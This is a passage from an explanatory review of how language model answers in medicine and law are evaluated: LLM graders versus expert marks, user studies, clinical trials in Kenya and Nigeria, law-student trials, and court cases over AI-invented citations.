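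Combining grades helped some of the weaker graders. Al Zubaer and colleagues took the lowest grade given by three smaller open models, which raised kappa in criminal law to 0.49, from 0.34 for the best of the three alone. For three larger open models, taking the median worked better and raised kappa in public law from 0.79 to 0.88. The improvement from taking the lowest grade suggests that the smaller models were often too generous, so the same rule could give worse results with stricter models.

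Neither panel beat GPT-5 alone. In the German medical study, pooling graders hardly helped. The best combination of five graders had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues had chosen the combination for its performance on the same questions. A panel seems most useful when an evaluator can't use the strongest grader, perhaps because students' work has to stay on the university's own computers.

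### Control answers

Evaluators without expert grades can at least test a grader on answers whose correct marks are obvious. In *GPBAM*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) did this by submitting three kinds of control answer for each of 81 German public law cases. Three open models grade each solution against a reference, and the median is the final grade.

| Control answer | Panel's grade out of 100 |
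|---|---|
| The reference solution itself | 100 |
| The reference solution to another case | 0 |
| A copy of the case facts | 0 |

The solution to another case is a good control because it is expert legal writing, with real statutes and the usual four steps, but answers the wrong question. The panel gave it 0, which shows that good legal style isn't enough to earn marks. The researchers call these controls the easy case, though, because a grader that can see the reference doesn't need legal judgement to notice that an answer is about something else.

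The graders differed much more on real solutions. One grader gave Claude Opus 5's solutions an average score of 90, while another gave them 70. All three graders still ranked the 32 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.95. They also gave their own solutions some extra credit, which the researchers estimate raised those models' scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points without changing the ranking.

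As a further check, Claude Opus 5 graded 21 of the solutions. Its grades had a correlation of 0.85 with the panel's, but they rose by only 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the panel's. The two agreed about poor solutions and differed most about the better ones, where the panel seemed too lenient about invented provisions and reversed conclusions, which a lawyer would hardly overlook. But no human examiner has graded these solutions, so Claude Opus 5 could also have been too strict.

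### Validating a grader

A sound validation starts with experts' marks on the same task, in the same language and on answers like those the grader will see. Answers from weak models are a poor substitute, because their errors may be easier to spot. The sample also has to be large enough. If the 45 Chinese scores in *HealMed* were independent, an ordinary correlation of 0.56 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.73. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 45 answers cover only 15 questions.

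The grader's agreement with experts needs to be compared with experts' agreement with each other, calculated in the same way. One overall figure may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether answers met the ClinConsensus criteria. The macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.77, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers. A grader that scored 0.77 against physicians on every model's answers would agree with them more than they agree with each other for some models, and less for others.

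Evaluators should also count wrong answers that the grader accepts separately from correct answers that it rejects. In the Polish study, the grader accepted about 85 per cent of the answers that experts accepted and 16 per cent of those they rejected. If p is the true share of correct answers, the share that the grader accepts will be

0.85p + 0.16(1 − p)

A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly would score about 78 per cent, while one that answers 30 per cent correctly would score about 37. The grader's errors therefore shrink the gap between the models from 60 points to 41. An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation to estimate the true share of correct answers. This works only if the rates are the same for every model, so the evaluator needs new expert marks when a much better model arrives.

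Correcting the average score doesn't show which answers are wrong or what is wrong with them. For that, evaluators need to know how often the grader catches each type of error. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two graders to check medical training data, the graders found three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Those numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but they are a reason to test how often graders catch each type of error.

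One way to test a language model grader is to take answers that experts have approved and plant a single error in each, such as a wrong dose, an invented statute or a missing warning. If the grader catches most wrong doses but few missing warnings, experts can spend their limited time looking for missing warnings.

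## What happens when people use the answers

A patient who asks a chatbot about a sore back may not think to mention taking warfarin. The chatbot might then recommend ibuprofen, which is a reasonable answer to the question as asked but dangerous for that patient. An expert who rates only the answer can't see the problem, because it comes from what the patient left out. To find such problems, researchers have to study people using the answers.

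### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

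Three groups each consulted a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95 | 99 | 91 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66 | 67 | 73 |
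| Participant's final answer names one | Under 35 | Under 35 | Under 35 |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 65 | 49 | 56 |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 45 | Under 45 | Under 45 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a control-group success rate of up to about 48 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

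Participants and models communicated poorly in several ways. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. Only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 per cent were correct, so people were hardly able to pick out the right ones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

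The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat exaggerated. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model working alone may have listed more and so had more chances to name a relevant one. People acting out a headache also can't notice a new symptom, as a real patient might. But the control group faced the same limits and still did better than the participants who used a model.

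Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model correctly answered over 80 per cent of exam questions on a scenario's topic, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but their success in each scenario was unrelated to that of real people. The Vals AI test of civil legal help, in which GPT-5 played the client, could have the same weakness.

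The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgets to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this by checking whether a model asks key questions before it gives advice. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's own account, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

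Researchers at Google built such questions into a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared this structured version with a basic one, the same model given only minimal instructions. Among users who answered a survey, 74 per cent felt prepared after using the structured version, against 57 per cent with the basic one. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations preferred the structured version. They considered 67 per cent of its conversations comprehensive, against 51 per cent of the basic version's.

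However, the clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with how the user felt. Only one clinician rated each conversation, so noise could be hiding a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute one kind of rating for the other.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read a clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

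Penda and OpenAI first tested the tool by giving it to about half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, in which the main outcome was what happened to patients. Three of the Penda researchers worked on both studies. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

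| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error, rated from notes (2025) | 35% | 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error, rated from notes (2025) | 57% | 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (2025) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (2026) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The reductions in errors were statistically significant, but neither difference in patients' outcomes was.

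One possible explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study their median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about a cough but doesn't write it down looks careless to someone reading the notes. The physicians who judged the visits also agreed only weakly about which ones contained errors (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), though random disagreement is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

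Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure. In the 2025 study, only about 39 per cent of visits had follow-up data. Patients may also be satisfied with an unnecessary antibiotic. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent).

The 2026 trial used a stricter measure, treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified without knowing who had used AI. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher,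 so the trial does not establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. As in the earlier study, the notes got better ratings with AI for both diagnosis and treatment.

The trial had too few patients to detect a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent, and they cite estimates that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit such clinics get better anyway. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted a second look at a child who "would have just gone home", and a specialist then confirmed the diagnosis. A few cases like this could matter a great deal to the families while barely changing the average outcome.

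Clinicians also often didn't follow the advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent.

### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, shows how much ratings can depend on whether the rater has met the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

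After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54 per cent of plans. They reported after 95 per cent of visits that the model had helped them provide better care, but the physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. Abaluck and colleagues picked these patients because the original plan looked especially harmful or the feedback had changed its rating a lot. The table shows how the feedback changed each group's ratings, in percentage points.

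| | Academic physicians | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that risk short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic physicians' assessments, but not in those of the physicians who had seen the patients. With 59 patients, chance could explain part of the difference. Much of the rest seems to involve high blood pressure, which the model often prompted health workers to address. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

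Laboratory tests, which don't depend on either group's opinion, also gave a mixed result. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, along with one that would have been positive.

Much less is known about the clinical tools in the Nature Medicine dispute. Ghassemi told Spichak there is not enough evidence that any of them improve patients' outcomes. Rodman replied that nobody necessarily expects a reference work to do so, which is fair if a doctor uses the tool only to look up a dose.

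### Law students with AI tools

Experiments in law have mostly measured the quality and speed of written work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

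Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), for which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues recruited 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the researchers consulted working lawyers to develop six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which plans its response before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources.

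LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent both substantially improved the quality of students' work in four of six tasks and saved time in nearly all of them. Students using o1-preview produced some invented material, while those using Vincent produced about as much as students without AI. A tool can therefore improve the analysis and still add an invented citation that could get a lawyer into trouble.

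Comparing people with and without the tool also accounts for the time they spend checking its work, which a test of the model alone would miss. One of the researchers notes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than writing it directly.

Another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, tested whether such help weakens students' own reasoning. Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors ran it with about 100 second- and third-year students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 per cent and did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better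 later without it. In the Turkish school trial, by contrast, students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam. Schwarcz attributes the law students' results to AI helping them understand the legal framework.

These trials show the effect of access to a tool, but they measure quality mainly by grading written work. No opposing lawyer attacked the arguments, and no client stood to lose money.

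### Invented citations in court

Court decisions give some evidence of what happens when lawyers rely on bad answers. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision by a federal court in New York. A man had sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply, which cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, his lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

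Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He penalized them for the original mistake, for failing to check the filing, and for choosing to "double down" when they should have corrected it. They and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

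The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, including cases where that person had no lawyer. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

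These cases show that invented citations can get past a lawyer and into a court filing, but not how often this happens. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI, 100 of them cite an invented case, and courts notice 20, which are added to the database. The database would also gain 20 cases if lawyers filed 100,000 such briefs, 50 cited an invented case, and courts again noticed 20. The share of briefs citing an invented case would be 1 per cent in the first example and 0.05 per cent in the second.

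The rise of 50 per cent in five months is equally hard to interpret. Models may be inventing more cases, more people may be using AI, judges may be checking more carefully, or Charlotin may have added older decisions. New rules could also lower the count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. If lawyers comply, fewer invented cases will reach a judge, even if models invent as many as before. An audit like Stanford's can estimate an error rate because the researchers choose the questions first and then check every answer, but it doesn't show how many errors lawyers would catch before filing.

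The database also contains little information about who was right on the law. In one ruling described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because their underlying case is good. Even then, the other side and the court have wasted time and money on decisions that don't exist, as Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned.

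### What ratings and trials can each establish

A bad rating is often more conclusive than a good one. A physician can tell without a trial that an answer recommending ten times the safe dose is unfit for patients. But an answer the physician finds nothing wrong with may still fail because the patient left something out of the question, misunderstood the answer or ignored it.

A randomized trial can show whether access to a tool changed people's decisions or health, but not necessarily why. The experts' review of the red alerts suggests that most of the advice was sound and that clinicians often didn't follow it. Without that review, the Kenyan result might have looked like evidence of bad advice, so trials still need experts to rate the text.

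The cost of a trial depends mostly on the outcome it measures. Running the model in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient, but researchers also had to phone more than 9,000 patients twice to learn what had happened to them. Studies of decisions can be much cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in eight weeks.

Publication takes far longer. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026. The study by Bean and colleagues used models from 2024 and was published in 2026. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model by then. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

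A trial of one product may not apply to another that uses the same model, because the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model can differ. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares answers to 50 patients' questions from the same GPT versions through different products, including ChatGPT and the interface that developers use. A developer could repeat a scenario study like Bean and colleagues' for each major new version, in the product that patients will use. A trial large enough to measure rare harms makes more sense for a tool that a health system expects to keep for several years.
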